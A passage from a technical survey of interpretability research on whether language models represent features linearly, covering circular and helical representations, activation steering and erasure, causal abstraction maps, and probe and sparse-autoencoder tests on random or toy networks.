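If the seven days lie on a circle, the vector from Monday to Tuesday does not lead from every day to the next. With the days at equal steps of 51.4° around a circle of radius 1 and Monday at 0°, that vector is (−0.377, 0.782). Thursday is at 154°, or (−0.901, 0.434), and adding the vector gives (−1.278, 1.216). This point lies at 136°, still nearest to Thursday and on the side away from Friday. Adding the vector to Friday gives a point that is also nearest to Thursday. The nearest day is the correct next day only when starting from Sunday, Monday or Tuesday.

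A rotation by 51.4° advances every day correctly:

x′ = 0.623x − 0.782y

y′ = 0.782x + 0.623y

This is multiplication by a matrix, so it is linear. Linear probes can also read the days. The dot product of an activation with Friday's direction is 1 for Friday, 0.623 for Thursday and Saturday, and negative for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Friday. But a linear regression that predicts the day's number, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, accounts for only 66 per cent of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle. As in Othello, whether the representation looks linear depends on the choice of feature.

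The circle therefore shows that not every feature is one line and that "one day later" is not a fixed vector. It is still compatible with the claims that activations are sums of features, that features occupy small linear subspaces, and that linear probes can read them. Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between the days might represent times of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Wording that expressed doubt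 between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, rather than to a point on the circle between those days.

They also examined about 33,000 excerpts from web pages. The surrounding text shifted the activations for all seven days together, and subtracting this common shift left seven separate clusters. Seven points therefore describe the week in this model better than a ring does. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so the same may not hold for a continuous quantity such as colour.

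### Helices for numbers

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is approximately

C·(a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …),

where C is a fixed matrix and T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line records the number's size, and each circle records where it falls in a repeating cycle. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 37 and 47 occupy the same point because they share a last digit, and the line separates them. A line and a circle together make a helix. The activation is linear in the nine functions inside the brackets but not in a itself.

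The helix is probably an incomplete description of how GPT-J represents numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's real activations with the fitted helix, it preserved the model's ability to add better than the same number of principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). The principal components did better for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

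Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

If β is fixed, this formula is the rotation that advances the week. If both numbers come from the prompt, it multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's, which no linear map can do. So a representation can be linearly readable even when the computation that uses it has to be nonlinear.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the circle of months. The circle of months is present where the prompt names the month. But at the final token in layer 18, where the model combines the month with the number, probes found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. When Feucht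 and colleagues copied part of this internal state into a plain addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114.

They traced most of layer 18's contribution to 28 neurons out of about 14,000. Each neuron in Llama's MLP block multiplies two weighted sums. In about 17 of the 28, one sum depended mainly on the starting month, day or hour and the other mainly on the number to add, so the block's nonlinearity supplied products that a linear map can't compute. The model had formed a circle of months but did not use it to do the addition. It may still use the circle to identify which month the prompt names. That would fit earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues, in which moving a day or month around its circle changed the answers of similar models.

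### Why linear structure might arise

One explanation starts from the output step. A language model turns its last activation h into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each word's probability proportional to exp(h·u), where u is a vector for that word. It follows that

log[P(queen)/P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

The log-odds between any two words are therefore a linear function of the last activation, even in an untrained model. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training also favours linear structure. It proves that, in a simplified version of next-word prediction with the context vectors held fixed, gradient descent leads the word vectors to represent concepts linearly.

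Lee and colleagues point out that this theory covers only the last layer, while the experimental evidence is strongest in the middle layers. Probes and added vectors for sentiment and political views work best there, and those for a group of features including truthfulness, flattery and refusal worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the reported nonlinear shapes come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linearity. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, and until someone solves it, the softmax argument is a poor reason to expect linear features in the middle of a network.

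An explanation that could apply at every layer is that the next layer can easily read linear features. A neuron can pick out such a feature with one weighted sum, and different neurons can read different features from the same activation. Lee and colleagues call this idea largely speculative. The related suggestion that linear codes are robust to interference has some mathematical support. If a probe reads feature i, its error is the sum of the other active features' values, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with the probe. If at most k other features are active, their values are no larger than 1, and every overlap is below ε/k, the error stays below ε. This shows that a crowded linear code can work, but not that training produces linear codes because they are robust. The capacity results count against a simple version of the argument, since nonlinear decoding would be better if the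 only goal were to use fewer neurons.

Co-occurrence in the training data is the best-supported explanation for particular shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word-embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Such models build their vectors from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M, whose entries measure how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. For months, the entry depends almost entirely on the interval C(i − j) between months i and j, counted around the year. For any such matrix,

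Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12),

and the same equation holds for the sine with the same λ. The cosine and sine are therefore eigenvectors, and together they place the months on a circle.

Years do not wrap around, so their vectors follow waves along a line, and a linear probe can combine the waves to recover the date. The same theory therefore explains both the circle of months and the linearly readable date. The predicted shapes closely matched those in a large language model. The circle of months survived in word embeddings even after the researchers removed every sentence that named two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models place stars and other celestial objects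 on a sphere.

Word-embedding models have no later layers that could compute with these circles. The circles can therefore form from the statistics of text alone, and finding one in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

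## Changing activations to test whether a linear structure is used

When a model's activations for the months form a circle, the circle may only reflect the statistics of its training text. To find out whether a model uses such a structure, researchers change an activation partway through a run, let the later layers continue from the new value, and check whether the output changes as predicted. In one such test, edits along OthelloGPT's "mine" and "yours" directions changed its moves as predicted. However, an output can change as predicted for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works.

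### Adding, erasing and swapping

Let h be the activation and v a direction in activation space. Three kinds of change are common:

- Steering adds a fixed vector, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers often take v to be the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. If the output shifts towards that property, the later layers respond to movement along v.
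- Erasure removes the component along v, h′ = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. To erase a subspace, one does this for several perpendicular directions. If the model then loses an ability, it probably needed something along v.
- An interchange intervention replaces the component with its value on another input, h′ = h − (h·v)v + (h_source·v)v. Take the sentence beginnings "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counter". If v carries grammatical number, swapping in the component from the second should make the model continue the first with "are".

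The same vector can't always be used for both adding and erasing. Yao and colleagues discuss a well-known study in which Andy Arditi and others found a vector for refusing requests. Arditi's team added the vector at its full length in one experiment and erased its direction in another, then reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both experiments worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length.

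The earlier two-neuron example shows how erasure can go wrong. That layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and the probe that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" points along (0.8, −0.6). Erasing the probe's direction changes the "cat" vector to (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the "happy" vector. A neutral text about a cat then has the same activations as a mildly happy text that doesn't mention a cat.

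### How well steering works

In 2024 Anthropic increased the activity of one sparse autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. But the results of steering vary widely between properties and models. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary steering with a curved alternative on two small chat models. The curved method computes quadratic or cubic functions of the activation, moves in a straight line in the space of those functions, and converts the result back to an activation. That straight line generally corresponds to a curve in the original activation space.

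For the first four properties in the table, the models chose between two answers, and the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of the matching answer. For the last four, another language model rated free-form replies out of 100, and the figures are increases in that rating.

| Property | Phi 3.5 mini, linear | Phi 3.5 mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
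|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons and the linear one in five. Curvature may not be the only reason, because the type of test also seems to matter. Linear steering barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers but raised its ratings for tone by 61 to 90 points.

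Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature directly, but their results are weak evidence for it. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into short codes, then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their codes. The ratio was often far from 1, but this can happen without curvature. The path is measured in activation space and the straight line in code space, so a perfectly linear decoder that doubled all lengths would give a ratio of 2.

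The effect of steering also depends on the input and the layer. When Raval and colleagues grouped Llama's activations for accepting correction into clusters, the best steering vector for each cluster differed substantially from the overall one. Earlier studies they review found that some vectors have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. According to Lee and colleagues, steering to change sentiment or reduce toxic language works best in the middle layers and weakens towards the final layers.

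One reason large doses can fail is that natural activations may lie on a curved surface, which a long straight step leaves. If they lie on a circle of radius 1, a step of length d along the tangent ends √(1 + d²) − 1 from the circle, or about d²/2 when d is small. A step of 0.1 ends 0.005 from the circle, and a step of 1 ends 0.41 from it. When Raval and colleagues tested artificial data on spheres, the two methods performed similarly when curvature was low, but on strongly curved spheres linear steering pushed points further off the surface as the dose rose. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that larger doses move activations further from their natural range and make the output less reliable.

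### Curved paths between days and ages

If the shape of the natural activations is known, researchers can steer along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To move from activation h₀ to h₁, linear steering uses the points

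(1 − t)h₀ + th₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

Curved steering uses s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), where u₀ and u₁ are positions along the curve and s converts a position to an activation.

On a circle of weekdays with radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. The curved path follows the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiments, the model's answers moved smoothly through the neighbouring days along the curved path, but along the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

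Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it gives without intervention. For weekdays, the total difference was 0.93 on straight paths and 0.34 on curved ones. For questions about people's ages, it was 13.49 and 5.21. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the difference was on average about 2.8 times as large on straight paths as on curved ones.

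They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² values were only 0.47 and 0.24. Some agreement between activations and outputs is expected because layer 28 is near the end of this 32-layer model. The results are good evidence that adding a fixed vector is the wrong way to change these answers, but weaker evidence about how the model computes them.

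*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure when a model predicts numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Fitting a curve usually requires labelled examples, but *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the curved surface from activations without labels.

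### What linear erasure leaves behind

Erasing a concept linearly means changing the activations until no linear function of them can predict the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, making the average activation the same whether or not the concept is present is enough. The best linear regression then predicts the same value for every activation. But a nonlinear function may still predict the concept. For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 or −1, equally often, when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Both averages are 0, so there is nothing for a linear method to erase, but the square of the coordinate is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

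OthelloGPT appears to be a real case, since nonlinear probes could read disc colours from its activations and linear probes could not. If all four combinations of disc colour and player to move are equally common, black and white discs have the same average activation, so a linear eraser for colour would remove almost nothing. This evidence comes from probes, not an erasure experiment, but it shows that a trained network can hold information that linear erasure would miss.

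Nonlinear erasure has a similar limit. Kernel methods, which Raval and colleagues recommend for complex structure, remove only what a chosen family of nonlinear functions can detect. If a model behaves normally after linear erasure, it may still be using the concept in a form that the method missed, or its later layers may have compensated for the loss.

### Activations the model never produces

Even a successful intervention may work by an unnatural route. Suppose two hidden values a and b determine the output

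a + max(b − 1, 0),

and b never exceeds 1 on real inputs. The second term is then always zero, and b has no influence. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the output is 0.3. Adding 2 to b opens the ReLU and raises the output to 1.8. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the network normally uses b.

Swapping parts of natural activations can also produce unnatural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) are in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from its centre. Enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the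 axes.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods of changing activations: adding the difference between two average activations, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces. All three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution, even where the model's behaviour changed as intended. Grant and colleagues also note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

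Moving an activation outside its natural range is sometimes harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part u satisfies Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh, so u doesn't change the result. But an unnatural activation may also activate a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the example with b. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the output alone, so they also need to check where the changed activation lies.

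### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interchange interventions can test a whole proposed algorithm. One proposal for how a language model adds two-digit numbers includes a carry variable, which is 1 when the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. This variable is 1 for 27 + 64, which equals 91, and 0 for 18 + 11. If we copy the 0 into the first calculation and change nothing else, the algorithm gives 81. A network that works the same way should also answer 81 when we copy the corresponding activations.

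To make that swap, researchers need to know which part of the activation holds the variable. They use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts the activation into new coordinates, with some of these reserved for each variable. If D keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to zero, the swap is

h′ = φ⁻¹((I − D)φ(h_base) + Dφ(h_source)).

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding swaps in the two always give matching outputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of test swaps whose outputs match. Distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains φ by gradient descent to make the outputs match.

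If φ is a rotation, each variable must occupy a linear subspace. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. No assignment of individual neurons to the variables for these results worked, but a rotation revealed them.

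### How any network can match any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is nearly empty. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds for randomly initialised transformers with probability 1, if the numbers have unlimited precision.
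3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

It follows that some invertible map gives perfect interchange accuracy. By the second premise, the activation determines the input, so φ can compute the algorithm's variables from the activation and write them into the reserved coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the algorithm's answer and output an activation that produces it. The third premise guarantees that such an activation exists. The map can therefore do the work that we would attribute to the network based on the test. The fifth premise is needed because swapping an activation with itself changes nothing, so the network's own answer stays in place.

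The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They first used networks with three layers of 16 neurons on the task of comparing pairs. Accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer with nonlinear maps but fell sharply at the third layer with rotations. The result with rotations alone might suggest that the variables are no longer there. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

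The next task was to identify the indirect object in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable for the order of the names. In the Pythia family, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters, although less accurately after full training. The alignment was 100 per cent accurate for randomly initialised models of every size.

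These random and small models do not satisfy the fifth premise, so the theorem does not cover them. The experiments could still produce high scores, even with a network that could not do the task, because each swap combined different inputs, which left φ⁻¹ free to output a suitable activation.

Simpler maps became accurate as training progressed. A nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. How complex a map must be to succeed may therefore be better evidence about the network than whether some map succeeds.

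Even with learned nonlinear maps, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for one pair-comparison algorithm, which copied the first object into its variable. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the maps were too small. Accuracy on the indirect-object task was also low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data.

### The dilemma, and why linearity does not remove it

Restricting φ to linear maps makes the test much harder to pass, but it assumes that the network represents its variables linearly, which is a problem if that is the question being tested. A failed test might mean that the variable is absent or that its representation is nonlinear. Allowing nonlinear maps avoids the assumption but makes success nearly meaningless. Probing has the same problem, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear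 representations because linear maps were more accurate when the model itself performed better, but they acknowledged that they could not justify this preference formally.

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can connect two parts of an activation that the model never connects. For example, suppose a model stores a person's gender as g, which is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and never uses it to choose a verb. Another value n determines the verb, which is plural when n is positive. "The man" has g = −1 and n = −1. Now use the coordinates z₁ = g and z₂ = n − 2g, which are an invertible linear function of g and n. For "the man", z₂ is 1. If we swap in z₁ = 1 from "the woman" and keep z₂, converting back gives

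n = z₂ + 2z₁ = 3,

and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as if gender controls the verb, but the link comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues found such a map for gender and verbs in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on only two coordinates. The same kind of map gave high accuracy for the carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. But erasing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1. The small drop alone does not prove that the model made no use of those dimensions, because it may have compensated for their loss. But similar maps could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which would be strange for a variable that should only add one ten.

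Another check is where the activations lie before they are changed. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Rotations are safer, but Sutter and colleagues proved that they can create the same illusion under stricter conditions.

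### Judging a map by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but keep the broad definition. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map gives complete control over the algorithm's variables, but they deny that all such maps explain the network's behaviour. Since researchers observe only a small sample of what a network can do, a useful map should help predict how it will handle new inputs.

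Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are of the same kind, meaning both matched or both mismatched. If the child has learned a general procedure for comparing pairs, it should also work with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict whether a language model will succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency. By this standard, the maps that failed on new names explain little.

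This standard doesn't require linearity, so it offers a way out of the dilemma. We can trust a nonlinear map if it predicts correctly where a simpler one fails. But testing swaps on new sentences is not enough. The false link between gender and verbs also worked on sentences the map had not seen, because both of its directions generalised. It fails to predict what the model does without intervention, since it implies that the model should write "the woman are". The carry variable is harder to rule out this way because the proposed algorithm gives the same sums as the model. In such cases, erasure and the arrangement of activations provide evidence that predictions of ordinary behaviour cannot.

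Geiger and colleagues also wrote that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly. They cited an example in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the position. For language models, the closest candidates are now the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to activations. Position along such a curve controls the model's answer but is not a linear function of the activation. However, the circle of weekdays lies roughly in a plane, and swapping the activation's whole component in that plane is a linear operation. The other curves lie in a 64-dimensional linear subspace because the researchers reduced the activations to that subspace before fitting the curves. Geiger and colleagues cite this work in a revised version of their paper but keep their statement.

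*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned nonlinear change to a model's refusal feature that works much better than linear versions. This result leaves open whether the model itself represents refusal nonlinearly, because a change can work better without matching the model's normal representation.

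## Tests on networks whose workings are known in advance

Nobody knows how a language model represents refusal, so a tool's results about it are hard to check. Researchers can instead test the same tools on networks they already understand. Some have random weights and have learned nothing, so any learned algorithm a tool finds in them is a false positive. Others are small trained networks whose algorithms people have worked out in detail.

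### Exclusive-or in a random layer

Suppose a layer holds two bits, a and b, and a unit u = max(a + b − 1, 0). The exclusive-or of the bits equals a + b − 2u, so a linear probe on this layer can recover it exactly, even if no later layer uses it.

A unit with arbitrary weights can also work. For example, u = max(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5, 0) is 0.2 when only a is 1, 0.6 when both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or is then 2a + b − 5u. Any unit works if its values for (0,0) and (1,1) have a different sum from its values for (0,1) and (1,0). With more bits there are more combinations to separate, but a linear probe can still read any property of the bits from a large enough layer of random units.

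Marks (2024) reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that probes could read the exclusive-or of two apparently unrelated features, a and b, from the language model Llama 2 13B. Commenters suggested that the model might compute many combinations of features early in case a later layer needs one, or that the exclusive-or might be a by-product of computing a and b with shared components, so that the activation for a differs slightly when b is present. One commenter passed artificial data through ten untrained ReLU layers and found that the exclusive-or became readable only if the input repeated each feature many times.

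Another commenter, using a different model, could read each feature with over 90 per cent accuracy but their exclusive-or with at most 75 per cent. This result is weak evidence for the exclusive-or, because "a or b" matches it in three cases out of four, and a linear probe can read "a or b" without a nonlinear unit.

If a probe can read the exclusive-or of two features, a and b, from a layer, probes for a alone could be unreliable. If b is 0 throughout a probe's training data, a and the exclusive-or are identical. If the layer stores them as two separate coordinates of equal size, the probe with the smallest weights gives each a weight of ½. When b is 1, the two coordinates always add up to 1, so the probe outputs ½ whatever a is. *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests why probes often don't fail this way. In a toy network, the largest weight needed to read an exclusive-or was 13.3, compared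 with 4 for a basic feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the basic feature.

### Probes on untrained networks

*Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports an experiment with two small networks trained to separate two classes. Linear probes on the hidden layers were perfectly accurate before training and after every pass through the data. Anyone who probed only the finished networks might have concluded that training had made the classes separable.

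In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) ran a simulation in which two numbers determine each input. They converted the two numbers into 256 random cosine waves and fed these to a ReLU network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly even when the weights were random.

Predicting the activations from the two numbers did separate random networks from trained ones. If activations mainly represent the two numbers, a linear function of those numbers should predict the activations. In networks 1,024 units wide, such a function explained about 20 per cent of the variance with random weights, 78 per cent after ordinary training, and 99 per cent after training with a penalty on large weights. A network that scores 99 per cent can still compute nonlinearly, because it has to undo the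 cosine waves to produce activations that are almost linear in the two numbers. In that network, 2,000 test inputs fell into nearly 2,000 different affine regions.

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested six pretrained image models. The models' activations had more of this structure than a random network's but were far from mostly linear in the factors tested. A low score does not rule out a faithful representation, since a factor stored along a curve would score poorly.

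Another approach is to run the same probe on many randomised copies of a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. For probes, the paper proposes the p-value

(1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

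The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. The paper reports three tests with 100:

- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they distinguishable from probes on random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places had an R² of about 0.45 on the input vectors of Pythia-160M. Random transformer blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better.

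Random layers do well because they preserve much of the information about which words are in the text, and words such as "awful" are already good evidence of sentiment. The first result therefore shows that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment, not that BERT's activations lack information about it.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the trained network and change the labels instead. Each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe's accuracy on them measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang subtract this control accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. Control tasks do not replace random networks, because a probe on a random network can still be selective if the real task is easy to solve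 from the words alone.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and the feature's score measured how well the language model could use that explanation to recognise where the feature was active. At larger sizes, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models, but at the smallest sizes the trained models' features scored higher.

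Part of the reason may be that text already has sparse structure, because any one word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum of the same features along new directions. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers may make data look sparser. They leave open which effect explains their results. When they replaced each occurrence of a word with new random numbers, the scores fell close to chance.

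Explanation scores are also higher for simple features, since a feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, so the random models' features did not become more abstract with depth.

The difference between trained and random networks is even clearer when the autoencoder training is repeated. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points. About half the features were stable, meaning that at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders contained a similar direction. For a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the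 explanations could still score well. Stability is good evidence that a direction reflects something the network learned, but it does not show that the network uses the direction.

### Modular addition

In 2023 Neel Nanda and others worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when 113 divides their sum. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few values of w, each a multiple of 2π/113. Its nonlinear steps multiply the values for a and b to obtain cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For each possible answer c, the network then computes a score from terms of the form

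cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

These terms are largest when c is the right answer. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this last step is linear.

An affine map cannot do any of the multiplication, although the whole computation could look linear because probes would find the sines and cosines both before and after this step. For any a, the average of cos(w(a + b)) over all 113 values of b is zero, and the same is true with a and b exchanged. If all pairs (a, b) are equally common, no sum of a function of a and a function of b is correlated with cos(w(a + b)), so the best affine fit from the representations of the two numbers has an R² of exactly 0.

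The result depends on which inputs the researcher varies. When the second number, b, is fixed, adding it is a rotation, which is a linear operation. A researcher who varied only the first number would therefore find an R² of 1, even though the step cannot be approximated linearly over all pairs.

### Onion representations

Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one token at a time into a state of fixed size. The smallest networks stored the token at each position using a different magnitude instead of a different direction. The stored tokens form nested layers, like those of an onion. Lee and colleagues list this result among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis.

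A single number can show how it works. Let three symbols x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 or −1, and store them as

h = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.01x₃.

If h is 0.91, it is positive, so x₁ is 1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so x₂ is −1. Adding 0.1 then leaves 0.01, so x₃ is 1. The decoder has to find each symbol before the next, which makes decoding nonlinear even though h is a linear function of the symbols.

The state holds all three symbols exactly, but linear tools would give a confusing picture of this code. If all eight sequences are equally common, a linear probe recovers x₁ perfectly, but the best threshold for x₂ is right only 75 per cent of the time, and a linear regression accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in x₂. Someone might conclude from this that the state has almost lost the second symbol. Erasing the direction of h removes all three symbols at once.

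Steering would work only at the right strength. Adding 0.2 changes x₂ from −1 to 1 without changing the other symbols. Adding 2 along the same direction changes x₁ from −1 to 1 instead. Csordás and colleagues tested their account similarly, by learning the scale for each position and using it to replace individual tokens.

### Toy models of superposition

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. One solution places five features in a plane, 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

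Suppose one feature is active with a value of 1. The dot product of the activation with that feature's direction is 1. With the two neighbouring directions it is 0.309, and with the other two it is −0.809. The network has to remove this interference. If r is the dot product,

max((r − 0.309)/0.691, 0)

gives 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. An affine decoder cannot do this, because two stored numbers give it only two dimensions to work with. At best it accounts for half the variance in the five features.

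The filter fails on some combinations of active features. When two features 144° apart are active, both of their readings fall to 0.191, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.618. The filter then removes both active features and leaves the absent one at 0.447. Linear storage with a nonlinear filter works here only because such combinations are rare.

A researcher who found the five directions would be right about how this network stores features but wrong to treat its decoding as linear. Finding the directions can be difficult too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations, each made up of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71 per cent of the variance, but three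 recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions, even when the data are a sparse linear sum.

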